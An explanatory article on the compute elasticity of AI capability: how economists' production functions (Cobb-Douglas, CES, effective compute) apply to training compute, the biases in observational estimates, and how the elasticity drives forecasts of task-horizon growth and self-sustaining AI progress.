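# The elasticity of AI output with respect to training compute, and when a constant elasticity implies a Cobb-Douglas form

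## Elasticity, training compute and production functions

The compute elasticity of AI output is the percentage by which a model's capability rises when its developer uses 1% more training compute and the same training method. Economists have used elasticities for about a century to describe how a factory's or a country's production responds to extra labour or machinery. Researchers who forecast AI progress now apply them to AI, treating compute like machinery and better algorithms like better production techniques.

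### Inputs and output

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Training compute (C) is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A slow cluster running for a year can therefore use as much training compute as a fast one running for a month. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) approximates training compute as the number of parameters times the number of training steps, so a developer with more compute can build a bigger model, train for longer, or do both. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to earlier work cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

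C covers only the training of the final model. Companies also use experimental compute (E) for trial runs to find better algorithms. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency (A) as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so A doubles if a new method matches the old result with half the compute. They illustrate this with the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold by this measure.

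A production function is a mathematical relation between the quantities of inputs that go into a process and the quantity of output that comes out. The label became standard among neoclassical economists by the middle of the twentieth century, as Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of Douglas’s Production Function Research Program*, recounts. For a trained AI model the relation is

Y = f(A, C)

where Y is the model's capability. Kasy argues that AI has a well-defined production function because every system has an explicit training objective, and one can measure output as the average score on it. That works for the objective itself. Capability in the ordinary sense, what a model can do for someone, has no such built-in scale, and researchers have to choose a proxy. The function also leaves things out. Data is the obvious one, and Cunningham and colleagues make it a separate input in their fuller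 models.

One common proxy for Y is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR, the evaluation organisation that maintains the measure, fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can work unattended. Since May 2026, the same page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

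The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI derives from a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Training loss, the oldest and most technical of these measures, is a model's average error when it predicts text during training. A lower loss is better, but no amount of compute can reduce it below a certain level, because language is partly unpredictable.

### Output elasticity

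Suppose a developer raises C slightly and Y rises in response. The elasticity is the ratio of the two percentage changes:

elasticity = (% change in Y) / (% change in C)

For very small changes this becomes a derivative,

∂log Y / ∂log C = (∂Y/∂C) · (C/Y)

where the symbol ∂ means that C alone moves while A stays put. On a graph with logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the elasticity is the slope of the curve. All of these are the same number. Economists also call it the output elasticity of an input, and the compute elasticity is the output elasticity of training compute.

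Because elasticity compares percentage changes, it is the same whether one measures the time horizon in minutes or hours, and compute in single operations or trillions. It does change if one replaces the output measure with its logarithm or exponential, which is awkward for an index like the ECI that has no natural unit.

Take an elasticity of 0.454, the value that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated for the time horizon from two families of openly available models. With 1% more compute, the horizon lengthens by about 0.45%. For large changes it is tempting to multiply in the same way and conclude that doubling compute, an increase of 100%, adds 45%. That is wrong, because percentages compound. A doubling amounts to about seventy successive increases of 1%, each of which adds about 0.45% to output, and seventy of those compound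 to 37%. The general rule, so long as the elasticity stays at 0.454 along the way, is to raise the compute multiple to that power:

2^0.454 ≈ 1.37 and 10^0.454 ≈ 2.84

A model with a one-hour horizon would reach 82 minutes with twice the training compute and 171 minutes with ten times as much. Its developer would need about 4.6 times the compute to double the horizon through compute alone. With any elasticity below 1, output grows by a smaller proportion than the input.

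### Power laws and the Cobb-Douglas form

The proviso in that rule is a strong one. An elasticity is a property of a curve at a point, and on most curves it differs from point to point. If output follows Y = a + b · log C (with natural logarithms), each doubling of compute adds the same amount to output, and the elasticity is b/Y, which shrinks as the model gets better. The relation whose elasticity never changes is the power law:

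Y = k · C^γ, or in logarithms, log Y = log k + γ · log C

Here k is a constant that sets the scale, and γ is the elasticity. Every doubling of compute multiplies output by the same factor, whatever the starting level. The curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

A power law has one input. The Cobb-Douglas form multiplies together the powers of several:

Y = k · A^δ · C^γ

Each exponent is the output elasticity of its own input, so 1% more compute raises output by γ% whatever the levels of A and C. Intuitively, an improvement in one input increases the contribution of the other by a fixed proportion.

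The Cobb-Douglas function is named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who published "A Theory of Production" in 1928. In *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, Douglas (1967) recalled that in the spring of 1927 he had charted employment, capital and output in American manufacturing from 1899 to 1922 on logarithmic paper. He noticed that the output curve ran between the other two, a quarter to a third of the way from labour to capital. Cobb, a mathematician at Amherst College, suggested the formula. Their fit gave exponents of about 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital. Douglas interpreted these in the same way as γ, so that 1% more labour, with capital unchanged, raises output by three-quarters of 1%. The function was already decades old. Douglas credited it to the English economist Philip Wicksteed, while Biddle (2012), in *Retrospectives*, credits the Swede Knut Wicksell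 and argues that what was new was fitting the function to data.

Cobb and Douglas required their two exponents to sum to 1, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. The economist David Durand later objected that this assumed what the research ought to test, and Douglas dropped the requirement from 1938 on. For AI, there is no reason to expect δ and γ to sum to any particular value.

Other researchers have applied the Cobb-Douglas form to AI with different inputs, and their exponents are not estimates of γ. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) use the stock of computing hardware and the number of researchers as inputs. Their outputs include patents, papers and chess ratings. They infer an output elasticity of about 0.20 for computing from the share of research organisations' value added that does not go to payroll. This does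 not contradict the elasticity of 0.454 for the time horizon, because the two elasticities relate different inputs to different outputs.

### Elasticity of substitution

Economists use the word "elasticity" for a second quantity, and the two are easy to confuse. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another while output stays constant. John Hicks (1932) and Joan Robinson (1933) introduced it independently, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. For A and C it is

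σ = d log(A/C) / d log M

where M is the extra output from one more unit of C, divided by the extra output from one more unit of A. When σ is close to 0, the inputs are useful only in nearly fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. When σ is very large, one will do almost as well as the other.

In the Cobb-Douglas form, M equals (γ/δ) · (A/C), so M and the input ratio change by the same percentage and σ is exactly 1. Because σ doesn't depend on the exponents, a Cobb-Douglas function with a compute elasticity of 0.1 has the same elasticity of substitution as one with a compute elasticity of 0.9.

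Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow removed the restriction to 1 in a 1961 paper whose history Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, has written. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution, and the form is

Y = (a · A^r + (1 − a) · C^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. Output is a kind of average of the inputs, and σ determines how well more of one input can make up for less of the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas form.

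The CES form keeps σ constant, but the compute elasticity can still change a great deal. Suppose σ and a are both 0.5, and A and C both start at 1. Output is then 1 and the compute elasticity is 0.5. If C rises to 9 while A stays at 1, output rises only to 1.8 and the compute elasticity falls to 0.1, because good algorithms are now the scarce input.

The AI literature also contains estimates of σ, but usually for a different pair of inputs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate σ between researchers' labour and research compute in the search for better algorithms. One version of their model gave 2.58, which implies easy substitution, and the other gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from no substitution. Even a firm estimate of this σ would apply to the production of A and would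 not show how a model's capability responds to C.

### Effective compute

Many forecasts simplify f(A, C) by assuming that the two inputs matter only through their product. That product, AC, is called effective compute, and the production function becomes

Y = F(AC)

Whitfill and colleagues start from this equation and initially assume only that F is differentiable. The equation implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency, A, has the same effect on output as doubling training compute, C, whatever the size of the model. The elasticity of output with respect to A therefore equals the elasticity with respect to C, so Cunningham and colleagues can apply estimates from studies of compute to algorithmic efficiency.

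The assumption behind effective compute, that a better training method multiplies C by a single number A, can fail. For example, if a new method saves half the compute on small models and nine-tenths on large ones, no single value of A describes it. The term also has other meanings. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it refers to the AI research input that physical compute supplies at the current level of efficiency, and Whitfill and Wu use it for the computation that runs finished models.

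### Two questions about the compute elasticity

A forecaster who knows the compute elasticity can convert expected growth in training compute into expected growth in capability, or use past capability growth to infer how fast algorithms must have improved. Whitfill and colleagues do both, using the time horizon as their measure of capability. Cunningham and colleagues use this kind of elasticity to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute.

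Whitfill and colleagues infer from steady growth in compute and time horizons that the elasticity of output with respect to training compute is constant, and conclude that F is a power law. Combined with the effective-compute assumption, Y = F(AC), this gives a Cobb-Douglas function with equal exponents on A and C. Without that assumption, a straight line on logarithmic axes for one training method shows only the effect of compute under that method. It doesn't show how algorithms enter the function or whether a better method would have the same slope.

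## What it means to hold algorithms fixed

The compute elasticity describes how much better a model gets when developers train the same kind of model again with more compute, an experiment they rarely run. The public record consists mostly of models released over several years, during which training compute grew and training methods improved. The slope of a line through those models on logarithmic axes, called the trend slope, is easy to mistake for the elasticity.

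### Partial and total elasticity

In economic terms the compute elasticity is a partial elasticity, whereas the trend slope is a total elasticity, which also includes the effect of any change in A while C was growing. By the chain rule,

d log Y / d log C = ∂log Y/∂log C + (∂log Y/∂log A) · (d log A / d log C)

If AI output is Y = k(AC)^γ, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute, then the partial elasticities of output with respect to A and C both equal γ. Suppose training compute quadruples every year while algorithmic efficiency doubles. Log A then grows half as fast as log C, so the slope of log Y against log C over time is 1.5γ. A forecaster who mistakes this slope for γ will overestimate how much extra compute alone would raise output.

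Real models scatter around any such path, so researchers fit a regression. In logarithms the production function is log Y = log k + γ log A + γ log C. A regression of log Y on log C alone leaves out log A, and in a large sample its slope approaches

cov(log Y, log C) / var(log C) = γ · (1 + cov(log A, log C) / var(log C))

The right-hand side follows from substituting the expression for log Y into the covariance. The constant drops out, and the covariance of log C with itself is its variance. The remaining ratio measures how much better the algorithms are, in percent, in a model with 1% more compute. When larger models also use better algorithms, the ratio is positive and the slope is too high, which is an example of what econometricians call omitted-variable bias. For example, if γ is 0.4 and models with ten times the compute have algorithms three times as efficient, the ratio is log₁₀ 3,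 or 0.48, and the regression gives a slope of 0.59.

### Task length against training compute

The 2025 LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* reports a regression of this kind, using METR's 50% time horizons and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The slope was 0.694, so ten times the compute went with about five times the horizon. The "kind of" in the title is a warning that algorithms were not held fixed. Qwen2 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used roughly as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. The fit was also loose, with compute accounting for 73% of the variation in log horizon. Release date accounted for more, as one would expect if methods improve with time.

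Using only GPT models, the author got a slope of 0.509. This restriction removes differences between companies, but OpenAI changed its methods from one model to the next, and there were only four data points.

Both slopes are above the 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated within model families, which is the direction the formula predicts. However, comparing the slopes with that estimate doesn't seem to give a reliable measure of how much algorithms contributed. Dividing 0.694 by 0.454 gives 1.53, which would mean that algorithms became 3.4 times as efficient while compute rose tenfold. That sounds reasonable, but the same calculation for the GPT models gives only 1.3 times, which is hard to believe. At recent growth rates, training compute takes about a year and a half to rise tenfold. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms improve threefold a year, which would make them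 about five times as efficient over that period. Theirs is one of several estimates collected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

The samples differ in too many other ways for the subtraction to work. Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores, and adjusted the compute figures for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. The LessWrong author used raw compute and a different set of models, most of which METR chose because they were among the best of their time. And if the elasticity changes with scale, two samples from different ranges of compute would give different estimates even with perfect data.

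### Bias that remains after controlling for time

Comparing models within one family avoids much of the problem but leaves few models to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this in its main analysis, using only three families of about five models each. As an alternative, it fits a line through every model with a compute estimate, which gives far more data but lets the algorithms vary.

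Another approach is to keep all the models and control for when they came out. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) includes a separate constant for each period and each company in its regression. This removes progress that everyone shared and any lasting lead one company had. It does not correct for a company saving its newest methods for its largest training run.

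Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out what a control for time leaves behind. His target was the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who had assumed that algorithmic quality depends only on the calendar year. In a simplified version of their model, loss falls with the amount of training data D according to an exponent θ. Let ε be the logarithm of how far a model's data efficiency exceeds the average for its year. The estimated exponent then approaches

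θ · (1 + cov(log D, ε) / v)

where v is the variation in log D that the year does not explain. The form is the same as before, but v is smaller than the full variance of log D, so whatever covariance remains has a larger effect.

The sign of the covariance between algorithm quality and dataset size is also no longer obvious. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make it positive. Or a company with better algorithms may stop scaling once it is ahead, while its rivals add data to catch up, which would make it negative. Whitfill proved that, under mild conditions, a positive covariance makes algorithmic progress look too slow and a negative one makes it look too fast. In his simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and as 93% with a correlation of −0.5.

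Controlled experiments put θ at around 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference means the bias led them to overstate the rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill called that a first-pass figure, since the two results could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Still, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite the objection in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* as a reason to doubt the original estimate, and a co-author of that estimate describes it in Epoch AI's essay as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

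Whitfill's preferred remedy is to run experiments in which the researcher assigns the compute. The researcher then has to decide what else to keep the same.

### Hard cases

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) defines a scaled model family as models that differ only in size and in the number of training tokens (word fragments). Taken literally, this definition would exclude most good scaling experiments.

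The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, is a simple example. Its best value depends on the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model widths, separately for each architecture, and fitted a formula relating the best rate to the number of parameters. They kept this formula fixed and let the learning rate change with model size. If they had used one learning rate for every model, some models would have been badly tuned, and the measured elasticity would have mixed the effects of compute and poor tuning.

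The balance between model size and data raises the same issue. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with ten times the compute must choose how to divide the increase. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) recommended increasing parameters 5.4-fold and data 1.9-fold, while the "Chinchilla" rule of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) increases each about 3.2-fold. Gundlach and colleagues count these as two different algorithms even when the architecture is identical. Llama 3.1 follows neither rule, because Meta trained the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same body of text. This is why Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would have reached the same loss under the ideal balance.

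Better data is harder to classify. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), switching from the 2019 text collection to the 2025 one was worth 12 times the compute for small models trained with 10^19 operations, while switching to newer model designs was worth 3.7 times. Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything left over after compute. An experimenter who wants to hold A fixed must therefore hold data quality fixed too, but can't just freeze the dataset, because the 2019 collection has only about nine billion tokens and a large training run would have to repeat it many times. A fixed filter isn't ideal either, because strict filtering helps small models but may hurt large ones, which need more text.

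Distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", makes C harder to measure. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. If a company distils its small models from its largest one, the small models look unusually good for their compute, which flattens the line fitted through the family and makes the estimated elasticity too low. One can either count the teacher's compute or treat a particular teacher as a given resource for every model in the comparison. With a fixed teacher, returns may fall off as the student approaches the teacher's performance.

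Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, makes "1% more training compute" ambiguous. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months its gains came from this later stage of training. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% more pretraining compute raises output by 0.4%, that 1% more reinforcement learning raises it by 0.1%, and that reinforcement learning takes a tenth of the total. Then the elasticity of output with respect to total training compute is

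- 0.5 if both stages grow in proportion,
- 0.44 if all the extra compute goes to pretraining,
- 1.0 if it all goes to reinforcement learning.

These figures differ because the hypothetical developer has divided the budget badly. At the best division, one more operation adds the same amount of output in either stage, and all three calculations give the same elasticity. The same argument applies to the split between model size and data. However, the best percentage split may change with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that reinforcement learning may barely work below a certain scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes.

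The last case is inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering, which C does not include. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) observes that models such as o1 and o3 use more of it. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that, within a range of a few orders of magnitude, a developer can use a tenth of the training compute and get the same performance with about ten times the inference compute. A comparison that lets both grow will attribute the gains from inference to training. Holding inference compute fixed can mean giving each model the same number of tokens or the same number of operations, and an experimenter usually can't do both because a larger model usually needs more operations per token. Giving every model as much inference compute as it can use is also becoming less practical. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes models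 that keep improving far beyond the most compute they used per task in training.

### A fixed rule for spending any budget

A workable reading is that "fixed algorithms" means a fixed rule that says how to spend any given budget. For each value of C, the rule determines the model size, the amount and selection of data, the learning rate, the share of reinforcement learning and the use of any teacher. The evaluation has its own fixed inference budget. If π stands for the rule, capability is a function of compute alone,

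Y = f_π(C)

and the compute elasticity is the slope of log f_π(C) against log C. Individual settings may change with C as much as the rule requires.

Careful experimenters already do something close to this. Patel and Han fitted learning-rate formulas for most of their model designs and searched for the best model size at every compute budget. This also explains why a result from one family may not carry over to another. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that predictions from a single family hold only for that family's scaling strategy.

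The definition should also require the rule to draw on the same stock of known methods at every budget. Otherwise, "use 2017 methods below 10^22 operations and 2026 methods above" would count as a fixed rule, and the elasticity would be absurdly high around the threshold. For forecasting, the natural stock is everything the developer knew at a given date. The elasticity then measures, for example, how much better GPT-4 would have been with ten times the compute and no new ideas. A researcher studying one architecture would use a narrower stock, and the two elasticities can differ if some architectures benefit more from scale.

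The elasticity is also meaningful only over the range of budgets where the rule for spending compute works. Nobody knows the best way to spend a budget that nobody has tried, and a rule that works well on small models can fail on large ones. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better tuning at every size might improve the scaling of their older architecture. Patel and Han suggest that the main value of model research has been to make larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A developer with 2019 methods and a 2026 budget might not get a working model.

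### Producing capability and producing ideas

Holding A fixed sets aside the process that changes it. Researchers find better algorithms by using their labour (L) and experimental compute (E), and that process has a production function of its own. In an extension of their model, Whitfill and colleagues write it as

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · (E^(1−α) · L^α)^λ

The left side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves. The exponent α gives the weight of labour relative to compute, λ measures the returns to research effort, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. The part in brackets is a Cobb-Douglas function, but its exponents describe research, and γ does not appear in it.

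Counting both processes gives a different total elasticity. The paper uses values of about 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, estimated for OpenAI. At these values, one percentage point of extra annual growth in experimental compute eventually adds about 0.31 points to the growth of A. If training compute also grows one point faster, the time horizon grows about 0.60 points faster, even with no change in the growth of staff. Faster growth in training compute alone would add 0.45 points. The 0.60 figure is the right one for forecasting the effect of growth in a company's whole compute budget, and the 0.45 figure is right for a single bigger training run.

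The Cobb-Douglas form for research is disputed. It requires an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research compute and labour, but one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is above 1 and the other is below. They inferred substitution from how companies' ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They had only 27 company-years of data and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute.

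The estimates diverge because the two versions of the model define the compute input differently. The version that implies easy substitution uses the raw amount of research compute. The other uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. In that version, training a bigger model raises capability directly but also increases the compute each relevant experiment needs. Unless research compute grows too, an increase in C therefore slows the search for the next model's algorithms.

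## What the compute elasticity does in forecasts of AI progress

The dates in a forecast depend on the compute elasticity, how fast training compute is growing, and how fast algorithms are improving. Whitfill and colleagues combine the three in a growth equation.

### The growth equation

The growth rate of output, g_Y, is the change in ln Y per year, and growth rates of the other quantities are defined the same way. Training compute that quadruples every year therefore has a growth rate of ln 4, or 1.39. Growth rates add when the quantities are multiplied. If compute quadruples in a year while algorithmic efficiency rises 3.5-fold, effective compute rises 14-fold, and its growth rate is 1.39 + 1.25 = 2.64, which is ln 14.

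Start from Y = F(AC), take logarithms and differentiate with respect to time. The chain rule gives

g_Y = [d log F / d log(AC)] · (g_C + g_A)

The factor in square brackets is the slope of log output against log effective compute. With A fixed, a 1% rise in C is also a 1% rise in AC, so this slope is the compute elasticity:

g_Y = (∂log Y/∂log C) · (g_C + g_A)

The equation holds at every moment, even if the elasticity changes over time. Forecasters who use it have to know what the elasticity will be. Whitfill and colleagues assume it is a constant, γ.

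### Algorithmic growth from experimental compute

So far g_A could be anything. Whitfill and colleagues pin it down with their law for the production of ideas, adapted from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. In the main version of their model it has no labour term:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ, with λ and β positive

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

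g_A ∝ E^λ / A^β

The growth rate is steady when the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. That requires λ · g_E = β · g_A, or

g_A = (λ/β) · g_E

If algorithms improve faster than this, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows until the two are back in step. If they improve more slowly, progress picks up. Substituting the steady state into the growth equation gives

g_Y = γ · (g_C + (λ/β) · g_E)

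A company that always splits its research and development compute in the same way has C and E growing at the same rate as their total. Capability growth is then proportional to compute growth:

g_Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g_(C+E)

All growth in capability now comes from compute, partly through bigger training runs and partly through the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

The forecast is sensitive to the assumption that the split is fixed. An appendix to the paper shows that the result would also hold under a changing split if the experimental share of compute equalled λ/β times the training share, and describes this as plausible. With λ/β at 0.95, the value the paper uses elsewhere, the two shares would have to be almost equal. Josh You's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies 90% for experiments and 10% for training. If a company with that split kept quadrupling its experimental compute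 each year but only doubled its training compute, the proportional formula would give a horizon doubling time of 7.1 months, while the full equation would give 9.1 months.

### If compute growth halves

If the elasticity is 0.454, training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, output grows at a continuous rate of 0.454 × (ln 4 + ln 3.5) = 1.20 a year. The time horizon then lengthens 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. METR measured the same doubling time for 2019 to 2025, but Whitfill and colleagues derived the 3.5-fold figure from METR's data, so the match doesn't test the model.

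If the growth rate of compute halves from ln 4 to ln 2, compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling. The effect on the horizon depends on what happens to algorithms.

| Case | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Horizon, per year | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates | 4× | 3.5× | 3.3× | 6.9 months |
| Only compute growth halves | 2× | 3.5× | 2.4× | 9.4 months |
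| Algorithmic growth halves too | 2× | 1.9× | 1.8× | 13.9 months |

Under the law for ideas, a slowdown that hits training and experimental compute together would eventually lengthen the horizon's doubling time from 9.4 months to 13.9. Algorithms would at first keep improving at the old rate, then slow down as ideas get harder to find and experimental compute grows too slowly to compensate. With λ = 1, chosen for illustration, the doubling time would be 12 months one year after the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this transition because it takes only months while compute is growing quickly. It would take longer in a severe slowdown. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but their growth rate would fall towards zero, and so would the horizon's.

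### Delays to long-task milestones

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data to reconstruct the company's spending on research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, and converted dollars into FLOP. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, reported by the news site The Information. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

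AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. It would complete them with 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend continued.

A slowdown in compute growth delays higher-reliability milestones more because they come later. At any date the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it reaches a length of one month at a later date, and more of the growth it needs happens after compute has slowed. If growth drops to a fraction s of its former rate, a milestone that was T years away is now T/s years away, a delay of T · (1/s − 1). If growth halves, a milestone two years away takes four years, and one five years away takes ten.

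None of these dates depends on the figure of 0.454. The forecasting rule is

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

The ratio in brackets replaces the product γ · (1 + λ/β), so a forecaster doesn't need to know γ or λ/β separately. This works only if the product stays the same after 2025. When Whitfill and colleagues let the elasticity fall as compute grew, the delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

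The baseline trend for these delays may already be out of date. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that in early 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its predecessor, from two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Starting from 12 hours, the old seven-month doubling time would lead to a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, in the spring of 2028. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and starting from 5.3 hours would delay the milestone to the beginning of 2029.

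### The assumption that compute limits research

The law for ideas has no term for researchers, human or artificial. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more compute. Their model applies only if compute is the main constraint on research, or only until such an acceleration begins.

They also checked what happens when the law includes human labour. If compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because they assumed that staff grows slowly. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff at leading AI companies triples each year. With that figure, if compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year, the same formula implies that horizon growth falls by 36%. But a company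 that can't afford more chips might also hire more slowly, and if labour and compute slow down together, the original result holds.

Labour from AI systems could make a much bigger difference. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI's contribution to the acceleration at a factor of 1.7. If that factor applies to the growth of effective compute, and training compute still quadruples each year, algorithms must be improving about 22-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold. METR's range is wide and covers only one company, but even a much smaller acceleration from AI labour would mean that algorithmic growth no longer follows experimental compute alone, and the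 forecast delays would be too long.

### Algorithmic progress as a residual

The growth equation also works in reverse. If one knows how fast output and compute have grown, and knows γ, the rest must be algorithms:

g_A = g_Y/γ − g_C

Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way. They take the part of economic growth that measured inputs don't explain and call it the Solow residual. For AI, the residual includes every cause of longer horizons other than training compute.

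Whitfill and colleagues applied this to the non-Chinese models for which they had both a METR horizon and a compute estimate, and found algorithmic growth of 1.265, or about 3.5-fold a year. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling the models 10,000 times, each time also drawing a new elasticity from a distribution around their estimate. The 95% interval runs from 0.667 to 3.614, or 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

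Small errors in γ cause large errors in the forecast because γ is in the denominator and the result is a logarithm. The figures below assume output growth of 1.2 and a fourfold annual rise in training compute.

| Compute elasticity | Implied algorithmic progress, per year | Share of horizon growth due to training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14× | 35% |
| 0.4 | 5.0× | 46% |
| 0.454 | 3.5× | 52% |
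| 0.5 | 2.8× | 58% |
| 0.6 | 1.85× | 69% |

Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.6 turns algorithms from the main driver of progress into a minor one. With an elasticity above 0.87, the formula would imply that algorithms had been getting worse.

Whitfill and colleagues note that their 3.5-fold estimate closely matches the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. The match is weak support, because the interval also includes much faster progress and Whitfill himself has argued that the 2024 method was biased. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of tenfold a year for all kinds of algorithmic improvement combined. With the same growth in output and compute, that rate would imply an elasticity of 0.33.

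The residual does have an advantage over estimates based on training loss. It includes improvements made after pretraining, and it measures progress towards completing useful tasks.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration in AI progress self-sustaining if it happens without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation of research wouldn't guarantee this, because ideas might get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

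Their condition follows from asking what happens when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort (R), which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. Past progress also affects directly how hard the next improvement is. With R in place of E in the law for ideas, these effects change the speed of improvement, dA/dt, by a total of

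(1 − β) + λ · η · ε_A percent

Here ε_A is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, and η is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability. If the total is exactly 1, dA/dt keeps pace with A and growth is exponential. Progress accelerates if it is more than 1, which simplifies to

(λ/β) · η · ε_A > 1

In the compute-only model of Whitfill and colleagues, η is zero, so the condition can never hold.

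Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research, λ/β, from the steady-state relation λ/β = g_A/g_R. Algorithms improve about threefold a year, and staff and experimental compute each roughly triple, so the ratio is 1.

Nobody has measured ε_A directly, so Cunningham and colleagues use the effective-compute assumption to set ε_A equal to the compute elasticity. This equality does not hold if new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. Data from Epoch AI give a compute elasticity of about 6.5 when capability is defined as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which means that ten times the compute adds about 15 points to the index.

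With these values the condition becomes 1 × η × 6.5 > 1, so η has to exceed 0.15. Because of the exponential, η is roughly the proportional gain in research effort from one more index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model raised its research effort by 15%. The threshold is inversely proportional to the elasticity, so it would be 25% if the elasticity were 4 and 10% if the elasticity were 10.

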